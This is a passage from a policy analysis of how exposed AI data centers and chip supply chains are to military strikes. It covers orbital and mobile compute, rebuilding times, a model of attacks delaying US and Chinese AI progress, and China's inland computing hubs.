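where ε measures how well the surface radiates (1 is perfect), σ is 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ watts per square meter per kelvin⁴, A is the radiating area and T is its temperature in kelvins. At 60 degrees Celsius and ε = 0.9, each square meter radiates about 630 watts. Heffernan (2026), in *One Million Satellites, 175 Gigawatts*, gives a total for Starmind that works out at 175 kilowatts per satellite. The figure comes from an investor website and is best taken as approximate. A satellite of that size would need roughly 140 square meters of radiator, with both sides exposed, and about 500 square meters of solar panels. These would be large structures, but Szondy (2026), in *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation*,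 gives the satellites a length of 70 to 75 meters. The calculation leaves out heat from the Sun and the Earth, so a real radiator would have to be bigger.

Launching enough satellites is the harder problem. SpaceX aims to add 100 gigawatts of computing in orbit each year, which it says "will require thousands of launches per year". Canales counts about 145 Starship launches a year that regulators have approved or cleared, and says the rocket has reached orbit twice. If 100 gigawatts takes between 2,000 and 5,000 launches, 145 launches could carry about 3 to 7 gigawatts a year. That would still equal several of the largest computing campuses on Earth, but only if Starship flew as often as permitted and carried nothing else.

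Canales also reviewed four independent cost models, which put computing in orbit at roughly one and a half to more than three times the cost on the ground. At Epoch AI's standard cost, that is $57 billion to more than $114 billion a gigawatt. Cheaper launches would narrow the gap.

SpaceX's satellites would communicate mainly by laser, with one another and with the company's existing Starlink network, according to an application notice from the FCC (2026). A satellite that holds a whole model can answer requests with a modest connection. Training across many satellites needs much faster links, which are easier to build over short distances. Google's published design for Suncatcher therefore puts 81 satellites in a cluster about two kilometers across. Spreading them out would make them harder to destroy together but would also slow the links between them.

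Constant motion does little to hide a satellite. One at an altitude of 600 kilometers circles the Earth about every 97 minutes, on a path that even amateurs can predict. Low-orbit satellites can change course, but large changes use a lot of fuel, and a 70-meter satellite covered in solar panels is easy to find again.

Large numbers would protect satellites better than motion does. A gigawatt would take about 5,700 satellites of 175 kilowatts, each worth perhaps $10 to $20 million at the costs above. An attacker using missiles would need at least one for each satellite, and a missile that can hit an object in orbit is likely to cost millions of dollars too. Such an attack would be slow and conspicuous, and the defender would lose far less for each dollar the attacker spends than when a $35,000 drone hits a campus.

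Weapons that affect many satellites at once would be much more dangerous. An American nuclear test in space in 1962 left radiation that damaged several satellites, including some far from the explosion. Debris can also spread damage. Russia destroyed one of its own satellites in 2021, creating more than 1,500 pieces large enough to track. Either kind of attack would threaten the attacker's own satellites. That may deter a country that relies on them, but would be less of a deterrent to one with few satellites to lose. According to Canales, the FCC accepted SpaceX's debris plan only for altitudes below 600 kilometers, but the company's layout puts nearly all of the satellites higher, where debris stays up longer.

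A constellation also depends on control software, ground stations and launch sites. The 145 permitted Starship launches are divided among three sites. Destroying the launch pads would leave the working satellites in place but stop the owner from replacing the ones that fail.

### What a working computer cannot hide

The number of units an attacker has to find and destroy varies greatly with the design.

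| Unit | Power | Units per gigawatt | Status in late 2026 | Can it compute while moving? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armada Orion | 10 MW | 100 | Product announced | No |
| Samsung floating data center | 50 MW | 20 | Design | Not in its planned moored form |
| Hainan cabin | Up to 0.24 MW on average | About 4,200 | Operating | No |
| Starmind satellite | About 0.175 MW | About 5,700 | Licensed | Yes |

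Unlike a missile, which can stay silent until launch, a working computer constantly draws power, gives off heat and needs some kind of link to its users. Moving a data center leaves all of these signs in place and, at best, makes the attacker's last sighting out of date.

Small installations are easier to hide than large ones. One densely packed rack at 250 kilowatts uses less power than a heavy truck's engine delivers at full throttle, so an owner could plausibly hide a single rack among trucks, farm machinery or small factories. An Orion gives off as much heat as 40 of those racks in one place. It needs a substation or regular fuel deliveries, and cooling it with air would mean moving about 550 cubic meters of air a second. An attacker with thermal cameras would notice it much more easily, though an owner could still hide it next to a factory that gives off similar heat.

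The data link matters most near a battlefield, where an enemy can locate radio transmitters. A unit that already holds the weights can avoid some of that risk by serving nearby users over a cable and transmitting only occasionally. It can also stop computing and transmitting when an attack seems likely, but users then lose its output just when they may want it.

### What mobile compute is good for now

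Mobile compute is best used to run models near military forces. A rack of 72 Nvidia Blackwell chips, the number that Orion's layout implies, has about 13 terabytes of fast memory. That is about three times what a model with two trillion weights needs, which leaves room to serve users. The armed forces can therefore run a very capable model in the field without a gigawatt of power. They need several separate units, each with current weights and its own power, so that the service continues at reduced capacity if one is lost.

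Keeping government services running is also realistic, because payroll, tax records and identity checks need far less power than AI training. The strike on the data center that handled Iranian military pay shows why a government might want a backup. A few racks in a container could take over such a system if they already had a recent copy of its data and a way to reach banks and offices. Keeping the container switched off until it was needed would avoid the heat and power use that could reveal it. However, the data would become outdated unless the owner connected it regularly, and without a tested plan for taking over, the container would be of little use beyond storing data.

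Frontier training would be hard to run on mobile units. Together, the units would need hundreds of megawatts for months, and those on land would have to pause training whenever they moved. Communication is a smaller problem, since methods like Decoupled DiLoCo could run over good commercial links. No company has reported training a frontier model on mobile units. For now, a company with 100 Orions would do better to keep them in place, each connected to a different substation.

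## How quickly could destroyed compute be replaced?

An owner who can rebuild quickly has less need to hide or fortify its compute. Relying on rebuilding costs little if no attack comes, and it suits an industry that is already expanding fast. Yandex restored its main services in three weeks, while Amazon's Gulf region was still disrupted after six months. Both companies could use surviving sites, however, and replacing the hardware itself takes longer.

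### The slowest part sets the date

An owner can order chips, transformers and cooling units at the same time, so a rebuild takes about as long as the slowest delivery plus installation. Most of the waits in the table are 2025 estimates from Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*. The transformer figure comes from a Wood Mackenzie survey of the second quarter of 2025, which the law firm Foley & Lardner cites.

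| What the owner needs | Typical wait |
|---|---|
| Tens of thousands of AI chips | About 6 months |
| A new data center | 1–2 years |
| A large power transformer | About 2.5 years |
| A large power plant | 2–3 years |
| More output from an existing chip factory | About 2 years |
| A new advanced chip factory | 4–5 years |

Some builders are much faster. xAI finished its first Colossus data center in 122 days. Larger sites take longer, and Epoch AI found that campuses needed between 1 and 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach one gigawatt. If the building survives and only its contents are lost, the owner can skip much of the construction. Epoch AI assumes about 150 days from a finished roof to first operation, which covers fitting out the interior and installing racks and networks.

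Transformers are the slowest equipment to replace. The average wait was about 50 weeks in 2021, according to Wood Mackenzie's *Supply shortages and an inflexible market*. By May 2026, the wait for some high-capacity units had reached four years, according to PwC analysts cited by pv magazine (2026). An attack that destroyed only a campus's transformers could therefore shut it down for longer than one that destroyed its chips. The owner's best hope would be to take transformers from a project still under construction, which would delay that project instead.

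Cooling equipment can also delay a site. In *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) followed a 50-megawatt building in New Jersey whose developer called completion imminent in September 2025. Satellite images from mid-December showed that the chillers for half the building were still missing. The building took 10 or 11 months in all, which they still consider very fast.

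They also describe an Oracle campus in New Mexico that had trouble with air permits and the route of a new pipeline, and faced multi-year waits for gas turbines. They now expect its first power in 2029. A rebuilt site would avoid much of this because it already has land, permits and usually a grid connection. Carnegie Endowment (2026) modeled what makes data centers competitive and found that the time to get power mattered more than energy prices or taxes.

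A wartime government could waive permits, but a shortage of skilled workers would still limit how quickly it could rebuild. Construction executives have reported shortages of electricians and pipe fitters, according to Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays*, although Oracle and its partners insist that their sites are on schedule. After an attack, repairing damaged sites would take crews away from building new ones.

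### Why growth makes up for losses

Suppose a country's computing capacity doubles every year, a single attack destroys 75 percent of it, and chips do not wear out. If capacity was 1 before the attack, the country had planned to have 2^t after t years.

If the attack also cuts new construction by 75 percent, capacity after t years is 0.25 × 2^t. It still doubles every year but reaches every milestone two years late. Construction might fall this much if companies paid for new data centers out of the revenue from existing ones.

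If every scheduled addition still arrives, capacity is 2^t − 0.75. The loss stays constant as capacity grows, so the delay it causes shrinks.

| Capacity, relative to the day of the attack | Planned date | Delay if construction falls by 75% | Delay if all additions arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Day of attack | 2 years | 10 months |
| 2 | Year 1 | 2 years | 5.5 months |
| 4 | Year 2 | 2 years | 3 months |
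| 8 | Year 3 | 2 years | 1.5 months |

In the second case, the delay in reaching m times the original capacity after losing a fraction d is log₂(1 + d/m) years. Even if the attack destroyed everything, the country would regain its original capacity in one year, because each year's additions equal all the capacity built before that year.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) derives the same relationship for an AI company that voluntarily pauses its research while its compute keeps growing. The company loses a fixed amount of research capacity, but then moves through later milestones faster than if it had kept working at full speed.

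The real growth rate has been higher than in the example. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the world's AI compute roughly tripled in 2025. If additions continued at that rate, they could replace all of it in under eight months. Epoch AI also estimates that in the third quarter of 2026 alone, Broadcom shipped Google-designed AI chips equal to 2 million H100s, more than the capacity of Colossus 2, the world's largest AI data center.

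### A model of strikes on American and Chinese compute

A 2026 model applies this reasoning to the race for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything. It measures progress in effective compute, which is physical computing capacity multiplied by software efficiency. If a better algorithm halves the computation needed for a given result, effective compute doubles even with no new chips.

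The calculation has four steps. The modeler first set a level of effective compute for each milestone, such as an AI that outperforms human AI researchers, or superintelligence. The modeler then forecast the world's compute and divided it between countries and sites using Epoch AI's data. China's share was about 14 percent, falling to 9 percent by the time of the strike, on the assumption that the United States partly closes off China's imports, smuggling and remote access. Third, the modeler used a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, to estimate the software progress that the compute would produce. Finally, the modeler removed some of the compute and calculated how much later each country reached each milestone.

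| Attack | Result |
|---|---|
| 50–90% of installed compute, once | Little delay |
| Chip factories and packaging plants only | Longest delay nearly ten times as great, but only if the attack comes early |
| Both at once | Similar longest delay, but later attacks still work |
| 90% of installed compute, then 90% of each month's additions | Much longer delay |

The growth effect also explains the first result. The second arises because most of the compute a country will ever use does not exist yet, so stopping production removes far more of it than destroying today's data centers. This advantage fades once a developer has installed most of the chips it needs, because cutting off the supply of new ones then hardly matters. Rivals would also have the clearest evidence by then that the AI was dangerous, so their case for attacking would be weakest early on, when an attack would take the least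 effort.

None of the modeled attacks delayed superintelligence by more than three years if they came in the last year of its development. Across the full range of attack dates, the modeler roughly estimates a delay of one to five years. Even that delay would require hitting several dozen sites, some with several separate buildings or grid connections. A strike could therefore give a rival more time but could not stop the project permanently.

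### Pooling what survives

In another of the model's scenarios, the government gives the leading developer 90% of the surviving compute and of everything built later, and the developer stops serving customers and uses all of it for research. This nearly cancels the delay from attacking data centers and chip plants together. If the attack hits only chip production, the leading developer can end up with more compute than it would have had in peacetime. A blockade of Taiwan meant to slow American AI could therefore speed up the leading American project for a while.

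If the leading developer had a share s of national compute, it is no worse off until the attack destroys 1 − s/0.9 of the total. For a 20 percent share, that threshold is 78 percent. In the model, 37 percent of the developer's compute initially serves customers, and switching all of that to research raises the threshold to 86 percent.

Epoch AI's estimates suggest that there was plenty of compute to pool at the end of 2025. OpenAI was using 10 to 15 percent of the world's working AI compute, and the five developers with the most compute probably had less than half between them. Ownership is more concentrated, with five companies owning 71 percent of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI. That would help a government that wanted to take control of it.

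This reserve may not last, because the more compute the leading developers already use, the less there is to take from everyone else. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an estimate that a single company may own between 10 and 40 percent of the world's data center AI chips. If the leader had 40 percent of its country's compute, pooling would leave it worse off after a 56 percent loss. Epoch AI gives an example in which the top two developers' share of world compute rises from 20 percent to about 80 percent in five years.

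Pooled compute would also be less useful than its total suggests. An attacker would hit the largest campuses first, so the surviving sites would be smaller and farther apart, and would have different kinds of chips. This would mainly be a problem for large training runs.

### Where the model could be wrong

The most important assumption is that construction continues on schedule. Investors and insurers might well refuse to pay for new campuses after an enemy destroyed the old ones. The modeler acknowledges this and treats the results as applying to a government willing to spend whatever it takes. That could be a lot of money, since Epoch AI expects spending on AI chips and data centers to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, about 3 percent of the American economy.

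The earlier example shows how much this matters. In every row below, capacity doubles each year until the first attack, which destroys 75 percent of it.

| What happens to new construction | Time to regain the original capacity | Delay in reaching four times that |
|---|---|---|
| All additions arrive | 10 months | 3 months |
| Half of additions arrive | 16 months | 13 months |
| No additions for two years, then the old schedule resumes | 34 months | 27 months |
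| The attacker destroys 90% of additions | 37 months | 39 months |

If fear leads investors to build half as much compute, the country stays about a year behind no matter how large its compute stock grows. Scaring investors could therefore do more lasting damage than the physical destruction.

The last row assumes an attacker that can keep striking for years. Ukraine could keep hitting Yandex, but the United States and China could each retaliate with nuclear weapons, so a long campaign against either is hard to imagine. The model's repeated attack is therefore best read as an upper limit on what strikes on compute could do.

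Growth could also slow without any attack. According to Epoch AI, additions to the world's AI capacity grew roughly sixfold in 2023 and have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI argued in 2025 that each tenfold increase in a developer's compute adds about a year to the time needed for the next project. If capacity grew by only 50 percent a year, replacing a total loss would take about 20 months, even if every addition arrived on time.

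Software progress is harder to judge. If the compute needed for a given result kept halving every eight months, as it did for language models until 2023, better software would make up for a 75 percent loss in 16 months without any new chips. But researchers find better methods partly by running experiments, and an attack would leave them with far fewer chips to run them on. The three-year limit also depends on AI speeding up its own development in the final year. If that acceleration were weaker or needed more compute than in the model, a late strike could cause a longer delay.

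The model counts lost chips and lost chip production but assumes that power equipment and staff are unharmed, which makes recovery look faster. An attacker that can reach a campus can usually reach its substation, and the waits for transformers are long enough to delay both new sites and repairs to damaged ones. The model also counts every chip at a damaged site as lost, which overstates the damage, since many would probably still work once power and cooling returned.

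### The factories behind the chips

Scheduled additions depend on continued chip production. *The Closing Window* (2026) notes that a small number of factories produce virtually all high-end AI chips. The Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) handles most of this production, much of it in Taiwan.

AI chips need advanced packaging, which joins the processor to stacks of fast memory. TSMC's version, called CoWoS, has been scarce for years. In July, the company's chief executive described CoWoS capacity as "extremely tight", according to Wang (2026), in *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*. In September, both packaging and TSMC's two most advanced manufacturing processes were still in short supply, according to Chen (2026), in *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight*. A country that lost its data centers would therefore have to get replacement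 chips from supply meant for other buyers.

TSMC is adding packaging capacity quickly and plans to go from an estimated 130,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026 to 260,000 by 2028 (AsiaAI.FYI, *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage*, 2026). Even in peacetime, packaging equipment takes at least seven to nine months to arrive (Chen, *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027*, 2026). If an attack wrecked the machines but spared the building, production might resume in about a year.

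A destroyed chip factory would be far harder to replace. Building one takes three to five years, according to the *International AI Safety Report*, and requires suppliers in many countries. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) cites an OECD finding that making a chip can involve more than 1,000 steps and as many as 500 specialized chemicals. Japanese companies supply much of the silicon and many of the light-sensitive coatings. Recovering from an attack on TSMC and several of these suppliers would take longer than replacing any one factory.

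TSMC's Arizona plants reduce the risk to the United States by less than their output suggests, because some of their wafers may still have to be packaged in Taiwan. A plan to rebuild American compute therefore depends on Taiwan, which China claims and could blockade. Attacking Taiwan's chip factories would also hurt China, which buys or smuggles in chips made there.

### What is worth stockpiling

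Storing new chips as spares is wasteful because they lose value quickly. Epoch AI estimates that AI chips become about 30 percent more cost-effective each year, so the $26 billion of servers and networks in a one-gigawatt data center could be matched for about $15 billion two years later. An owner who kept that equipment in storage would also lose the work it could have done in those two years. It makes more sense to run spare chips on jobs that can stop at short notice, or to keep old chips that companies would otherwise throw away.

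Chips that have been sold but not yet installed could replace some of those destroyed. Epoch AI estimates that companies had sold chips equal to 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, but that only about 16 million were running if installation took three months. The other 4 million were in transit, in storage or waiting for power. If an attack destroyed three-quarters of the working chips and all production stopped, installing that backlog would raise capacity from 25 to 50 percent of its former level. Some of the uninstalled chips would be at the attacked campuses, though, and the backlog would be smaller if installation took less than three months.

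Electrical equipment is a much better candidate for keeping spares, because it keeps its value and takes years to replace. The Carnegie Endowment estimates that a one-year delay would cost the owner of a 100-megawatt American data center more than $500 million over the site's life. A $10 million spare transformer would be worth buying if it had more than a 2 percent chance of preventing such a delay. Owners may overlook spare transformers because transformers seldom fail in peacetime. The bomber bases of the 1950s lacked spare control surfaces for the same reason.

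Utilities have tried stockpiling on a small scale. Many bought extra pole-top transformers in 2022 and 2023, after which orders fell and waits eased, according to Wood Mackenzie's *4 years into a difficult transformers market in the US*. Large transformers are harder to stock because buyers often order custom designs and few factories make them. The Foreign Policy Research Institute, which wants a national reserve of grid equipment, counts only two American plants that can build the large units needed by data centers important to defense. Buying for a reserve now would lengthen the wait for everyone else until new factories opened. Companies have announced about $1.8 billion of new transformer manufacturing in North America, but Power Magazine reports that Wood Mackenzie still expects the shortage of one type common at data centers to get worse.

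The US government has at least made a legal case for helping. In April 2026 President Trump found under the Defense Production Act that grid equipment and its supply chains were essential to national defense (Sofi, 2026, *The Political Constraint on America's Data-Center Power Buildout*). Less than three months later, New York's governor stopped new hyperscale data centers for a year, partly so that residents would not have to pay for power lines that might never be needed. A reserve of transformers would raise the same argument about who pays. It would also work only if the owners of several campuses agreed on a common design and kept the spares away from the transformers already in use.

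## Does China's inland computing program make its compute harder to destroy?

A country could get some protection almost free if companies had commercial reasons to build data centers far from likely attackers. China is a test case. Since 2022, its East Data West Computing program has steered data centers from the crowded east coast toward regions with cheap electricity, some about 1,000 km from the sea. A military purpose for the program would have a precedent, since China moved much of its industry inland in the 1960s for fear of war.

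### Eight hubs and ten clusters

China's main economic planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), chose eight regions as computing hubs in its *Implementation Plan for the Computing Hub* (2021). Four have many users: the areas around Beijing, Shanghai, Hong Kong, and the inland pair of Chengdu and Chongqing. The other four, Inner Mongolia, Ningxia, Gansu and Guizhou, have plenty of renewable energy and a suitable climate. The government launched the program in February 2022 with plans for ten data center clusters inside the hubs, according to Xinhua's *China empowers green, digital future with mega data project* (2022).

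The plan divides work by urgency. The four western hubs were to start with back-office processing, offline analysis, storage and backup. Data centers inside cities would handle jobs such as high-frequency trading, with a one-way delay of no more than 10 milliseconds. The clusters would handle work such as video calls and AI inference, with a delay of up to 20 milliseconds. A signal covers about 4,000 km of fiber in 20 milliseconds, so distance alone would not stop western sites from serving eastern users. Xinhua's *Inside China's "unlikely" AI computing hub* (2026) reports a delay of under 5 milliseconds between Inner Mongolia and Beijing, and promotes Inner Mongolia for real-time inference as well as training.

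Officials expected the program to attract hundreds of billions of yuan a year, according to Caixin's *China Unveils Vast Plan to Build Regional Data Center Clusters* (2022). But direct investment in the eight hubs had reached only 43.5 billion yuan, about $6 billion, by June 2024, according to Hanso's *More Than Meets the AI* (2025), an analysis for an Estonian defense think tank. Two years later, Xinhua put the combined investment of leading private computing companies in Inner Mongolia alone at more than 200 billion yuan. The last two figures may not be comparable, but the AI boom has clearly sped up construction.

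By the end of March 2026, China had 1.88 million petaflops of AI computing capacity (a petaflop is a thousand trillion calculations a second), according to China.com's *东数西算八大枢纽节点对比* (2026). The eight hubs held more than 80 percent of it, according to a People's Daily article that the People's Government of Hunan Province republished as *China Steps up Efforts to Build Integrated Nationwide Computing Power Network* (2026). It is hard to tell from that share how much capacity has moved west, because the hubs include the regions around Beijing, Shanghai and Hong Kong. ChinaTalk's *"Eastern Data, Western Compute" is Fake* argues that the government is backing away from its promise to move data centers. Inner Mongolia's capacity has grown fast, however, and its 363,000 petaflops in August equaled about a fifth of the national total in March.

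Many of the early western data centers were half empty. Hanso cites a Beijing industry association that found only 34 to 41 percent of racks in use at the Gui'an, Qingyang and Zhongwei clusters, and those were often used for storage. Chinese analysts joked that the program had become "Eastern Data Western Storage". Some local governments had built data centers to get subsidies without first finding customers.

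The government wants to join all this into one national network that sends each job to a site with spare capacity. In its *算力互联互通行动计划*, a plan for connecting computing centers, it aims to have basically all public computing on common standards by 2028. A laboratory in Shenzhen already monitors 1.37 million petaflops, about 72 percent of the national total. After an attack, such a network could help surviving sites take over the work of damaged ones. But many applications still run only on particular chips or software, and Hanso reports that western sites have been unable to do some eastern jobs.

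### The evidence for a security motive

Cheaper electricity alone is reason enough to build in the west. China.com gives average industrial prices of 0.2 to 0.35 yuan per kilowatt-hour at the western hubs and 0.6 to 1 yuan in the east. Even at the smallest gap between those ranges, 0.25 yuan, a data center drawing 100 megawatts all year would save about 220 million yuan, or $33 million. Land is also cheaper, and Inner Mongolia's cold air can cool servers for nearly ten months of the year.

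Beijing also wanted to help poorer regions. Groenewegen-Lau, in *Oceans of data lift all boats*, describes how the city of Zhongwei moved farmers to make way for a data center park. China Brief's *Energy and AI Coordination in the 'Eastern Data Western Computing' Plan* (2025) also emphasizes energy and development. A planner at a government research center said in the China Securities Journal (2022) that the program was partly a way to fill data centers in the west that nobody was using.

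The security provisions in the 2021 plan are about protecting networks and data from leaks and intrusion. The plan never mentions war or enemy attack, sets no minimum distance between data centers, and does not call for burying or strengthening buildings. A few months later, President Xi Jinping called for "secure and controllable" information infrastructure in a speech quoted in *« Données à l'Est, calcul à l'Ouest »* (Opalinski, 2026). That phrase could cover resistance to bombing, but in Chinese policy it usually refers to cyberattacks and dependence on foreign technology.

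The plan's rules on layout are stronger evidence against a military motive. Under the plan, each western hub could generally have only one cluster, and officials were to encourage large data centers to gather there. The National Data Administration (2024), which now coordinates the program, lists large-scale, intensive construction in the hubs as the first feature of the national network, and calls the result a "reservoir" of computing. American planners in 1951, by contrast, wanted new industrial areas to be small and far enough apart that they would not become targets.

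Commentators have gone further than the documents. The China.com guide, which reads like trade marketing, says that moving sensitive financial and government data west gives China a distributed layout with backup in case of disaster. Hanso points out that the military could use the program's computing for battlefield AI, and cites an article from a Chinese military website on generative AI in combat. This is evidence of a possible military use, but it doesn't show that China chose the data centers' locations to help them survive a war.

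There is therefore little public evidence that security is a motive for the inland computing program. China could still have a secret security motive, since it kept its last inland construction program out of public view for more than 15 years.

### The Third Front

In 1964 Mao Zedong, who feared war with the United States and increasingly with the Soviet Union, ordered a new industrial base deep in the interior. He called it the Third Front, with the coast as the first. Its factories were supposed to be dispersed, hidden and close to mountains, and some were built in caves.

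The Third Front ran until about 1980 and cost some 205 billion yuan, nearly 40 percent of state construction spending over that period. Its share was more than half between 1966 and 1970. The government built about 1,100 large and medium-sized factories, mines and research institutes across 13 provinces and regions. In *Mao's Third Front* (2020), the historian Covell Meyskens estimates that the program mobilized 15 million people.

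Following the siting rule made production expensive. The Second Automobile Works, a truck maker in Hubei province, had to haul parts between workshops spread along roughly 30 km of valleys. Near Chongqing, more than 60,000 people spent 17 years hollowing out a mountain for a reactor that would make plutonium for bombs. The government canceled the project in 1984, before it had produced anything, because relations with both enemies had improved.

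The economist Barry Naughton, in *The Third Front* (1988), concluded that the program did more far-reaching damage to China's economy than the Cultural Revolution did. Meyskens gives more weight to the railways and industry the program brought to poor regions. Jingting Fan and Ben Zou, in *Industrialization from Scratch* (2021), found lasting benefits in the places that received the plants. These verdicts are compatible, because a factory can help the county that gets it even if the money would have produced more elsewhere. Nobody attacked China, so the protection the program offered was never tested.

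East Data West Computing has sites in some of the same provinces as the Third Front, including Guizhou, Gansu and Ningxia. But its largest construction sites are on open grassland in Inner Mongolia, which the Third Front's planners treated as exposed frontier because neighboring Mongolia was a Soviet ally. China also publicizes the new program's sites, although it hid those of the Third Front.

Both programs put distance between producers and customers. A private data line of one gigabit a second costs about 160,000 yuan a month, which can be three-quarters of the total cost of some computing jobs. Distance is much less of a problem for training a model than for serving users, since training needs few exchanges with the coast once the data has arrived. Moving such work inland costs little and may even save money, which moving a truck factory inland rarely did.

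### Distance helps, clustering hurts

The Horinger cluster, near Inner Mongolia's capital, is about 550 km from the sea and nearly 2,000 km from Taipei. Gui'an, in Guizhou, is also about 550 km from the nearest coast, Qingyang is more than 900 km and Zhongwei is more than 1,000 km. These sites are beyond the range of small drones and many air-launched missiles, at least if the launching aircraft stay offshore. An American Tomahawk cruise missile, with a range of roughly 1,600 km, could reach Horinger from a ship. But it would have to fly over defended Chinese territory for more than half an hour, whereas a data center in Shanghai might get a few minutes' warning.

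The inland program protects only some of China's important computing. Sinocities' *Mapping China's inland data centers* notes that most existing Chinese data centers are in or near big cities, largely on the east coast. The 2021 plan left the most urgent work there. In a war over Taiwan, factories, banks and payment systems would still depend heavily on the most exposed sites unless their operators had arranged to use data centers in the west.

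Clustering makes the inland data centers easier to target once an attacker can reach the interior. Anyone can learn a lot about such sites from commercial satellite images. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used them to identify three zones of nearly identical three-story buildings on Huawei's Horinger campus. One zone had only a few rooftop cooling towers, so they concluded that it probably held ordinary servers and excluded it from their estimate. In the other two, they found four buildings with enough cooling for 286 megawatts of IT power. Blurred colors on some of the fans showed that they were turning.

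Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) tracks the campus building by building. The power figures in the table are lower than the cooling could support because Epoch assumes about 76 percent of the rack space is full.

| Building | Seen operating | IT power | H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | June 2025 | 42 MW | 19,000 |
| 4 | May 2026 | 45 MW | 22,000 |
| 5 | August 2026 | 83 MW | 40,000 |
| 2 | Expected December 2026 | 46 MW | 23,000 |

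The three working buildings hold the equivalent of about 81,000 H100 chips, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000. Building 5 has about half of that, so it would be the obvious target for an attacker with one effective weapon.

Even so, the Huawei campus in Horinger holds only about 4 percent of China's computing capacity, if the national total counts 16-bit calculations, as is usual for AI chips. Cottier and Bye think only two other Chinese sites are likely to match or slightly exceed it. Colossus 2, in Tennessee, had 14 times as much capacity as the Horinger campus when they compared the two, and about 18 times as much by early December. China's compute is therefore harder to cripple with one raid than its large clusters might suggest, mostly because China has not been able to get enough advanced chips to fill a giant campus.

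That may change as the clusters grow. Epoch AI expects Huawei's campus to reach 351 megawatts by early 2028, and according to one unconfirmed report it will grow to as many as 50 buildings. CCTV's *算力网加速织就 助力数字中国建设* (2026) counts 26 computing centers in large-scale construction across the wider Horinger area. At Ulanqab, also in Inner Mongolia, 22 projects are under way in a single development zone. The city's data centers should use 9 billion kilowatt-hours this year, an average of about one gigawatt. China Daily's *Ulaanqab seen as hub for mega AI data centers* (2026) reports that the energy company Envision has finished what it calls the world's largest single-unit AI computing facility there.

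Separate buildings do not protect a cluster much if they share a power supply. Suppose that 26 equal data centers draw on four substations, and an attacker has ten weapons, each with a 50 percent chance of destroying its target. Firing them at ten of the buildings would destroy an average of 19 percent of the capacity. Firing them at the substations instead would cut off an average of 81 percent, minus whatever backup generators could carry. Ulanqab plans to manage its new industrial park as one power distribution unit. The equipment that gathers power from the park's wind and solar farms will be easier to destroy than the farms themselves, which will be spread over a large area.

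Moving inland shortens one vulnerable connection, the power line. Eastern cities get some of their power from the west over transmission lines that can be more than 1,000 km long, while a data center at Ulanqab can draw on nearby wind farms. The inland data center needs more fiber to reach its users, but this is probably a good trade because fiber is cheaper to duplicate and quicker to mend than a high-voltage line. Some fiber routes are indirect, however. Data from Qingyang travels west to Lanzhou and then southeast to Xi'an before continuing to the coast, which adds distance and more places where the line can be cut.

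### The caves of Guizhou

The part of the program most like Third Front construction is in Guizhou, where Tencent built a data center in tunnels under a hill near Gui'an. It has planned room for about 300,000 servers. At 400 watts each, a plausible figure for ordinary servers, they would use 120 megawatts, much more than a site used only to store backup files would need.

CCTV's *算力网加速织就 八大枢纽各展所长* (2026) praises Guizhou's caves for their natural coolness. The rock also protects against drones, fragments and ordinary bombs, and Tencent has described the cave site as a disaster-recovery center. Like any buried site, it depends on outside power and vents. AI servers would need far more of both, since they can use more than ten times as much power as ordinary servers in the same space. Most new AI capacity in the western hubs is going into ordinary buildings, and the Gui'an cluster also has many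 of them.

### Planning for attack

American companies also choose sites for power, land and tax breaks, and their sites are larger and more concentrated than China's. In a Modern War Institute article, two Naval War College writers list plans for an 11-gigawatt campus in Texas, a 7.2-gigawatt one in Montana, and a site in rural Utah where a 9-gigawatt power station would depend on a dedicated gas pipeline. They think defense planners "will need to consider" how to protect such places, which suggests that nobody did so when choosing the sites. The Pentagon has since issued general guidance on drones. Oceans also separate the United States from its main rivals, so its companies, unlike China's, can ignore the risk of building near the coast.

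The attacks of 2026 have started a public discussion in China, mostly about other countries' data centers. In July, Iran attacked Amazon's data center in Bahrain again, this time with cruise missiles, according to the blog post *数据中心正在成为导弹的靶子* ("Data centers are becoming targets for missiles", 2026). The July attack may explain why Amazon later lost the data in all of its Bahrain zones, since a single near miss in March could hardly have caused that loss.

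The post argues that the US military turned commercial data centers into legitimate targets by relying on them for intelligence and drone operations. It also makes wild claims without evidence, including that the attack cut the efficiency of American intelligence analysis by 90 percent. Tencent Technology's *中东数据中心遭袭* (2026) is more sober. It describes data centers as physical facilities that nobody can hide, and war as one of the forces that now shape where companies build them. The China News Service (2026) relayed a CNN article on how unusual it was to bomb data centers rather than hack them.

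The same reasoning would apply to Horinger if the Chinese military used computing there. But official media still advertise the hubs as a success. On October 27, less than three weeks after Ukraine's first strike on Yandex, CCTV aired a report that toured all eight hubs and described what each one does best. CCTV mentioned cheap power, cool air and fast connections, but not protection for the hubs. China may have defenses and wartime plans that it does not discuss, and its air defenses cover much more than data centers.

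Beijing could make the clusters more resilient without moving any data centers. Under the 2021 plan, officials are already supposed to set entry standards for new data centers in the clusters, covering their size, energy efficiency and how fully they use their racks. Also requiring separate substations and a second fiber route would be a small addition, and much cheaper to make before the 26 centers at Horinger are finished than after.

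## Does vulnerable compute invite a first strike or restrain a race?

If China gave the data centers at Horinger separate substations, an American attack on them would achieve less. American leaders might lose interest in attacking, or they might decide that China was preparing to build a decisive AI system behind its new defenses and attack before the work was finished. Strategists disagree about which reaction to expect, and therefore about whether governments should protect their compute.

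### Schelling's burglar

The economist Thomas Schelling studied the fear behind first strikes in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (Schelling 1958). In his example, an armed homeowner goes downstairs at night and meets an armed burglar. Both would rather the burglar left quietly, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to.

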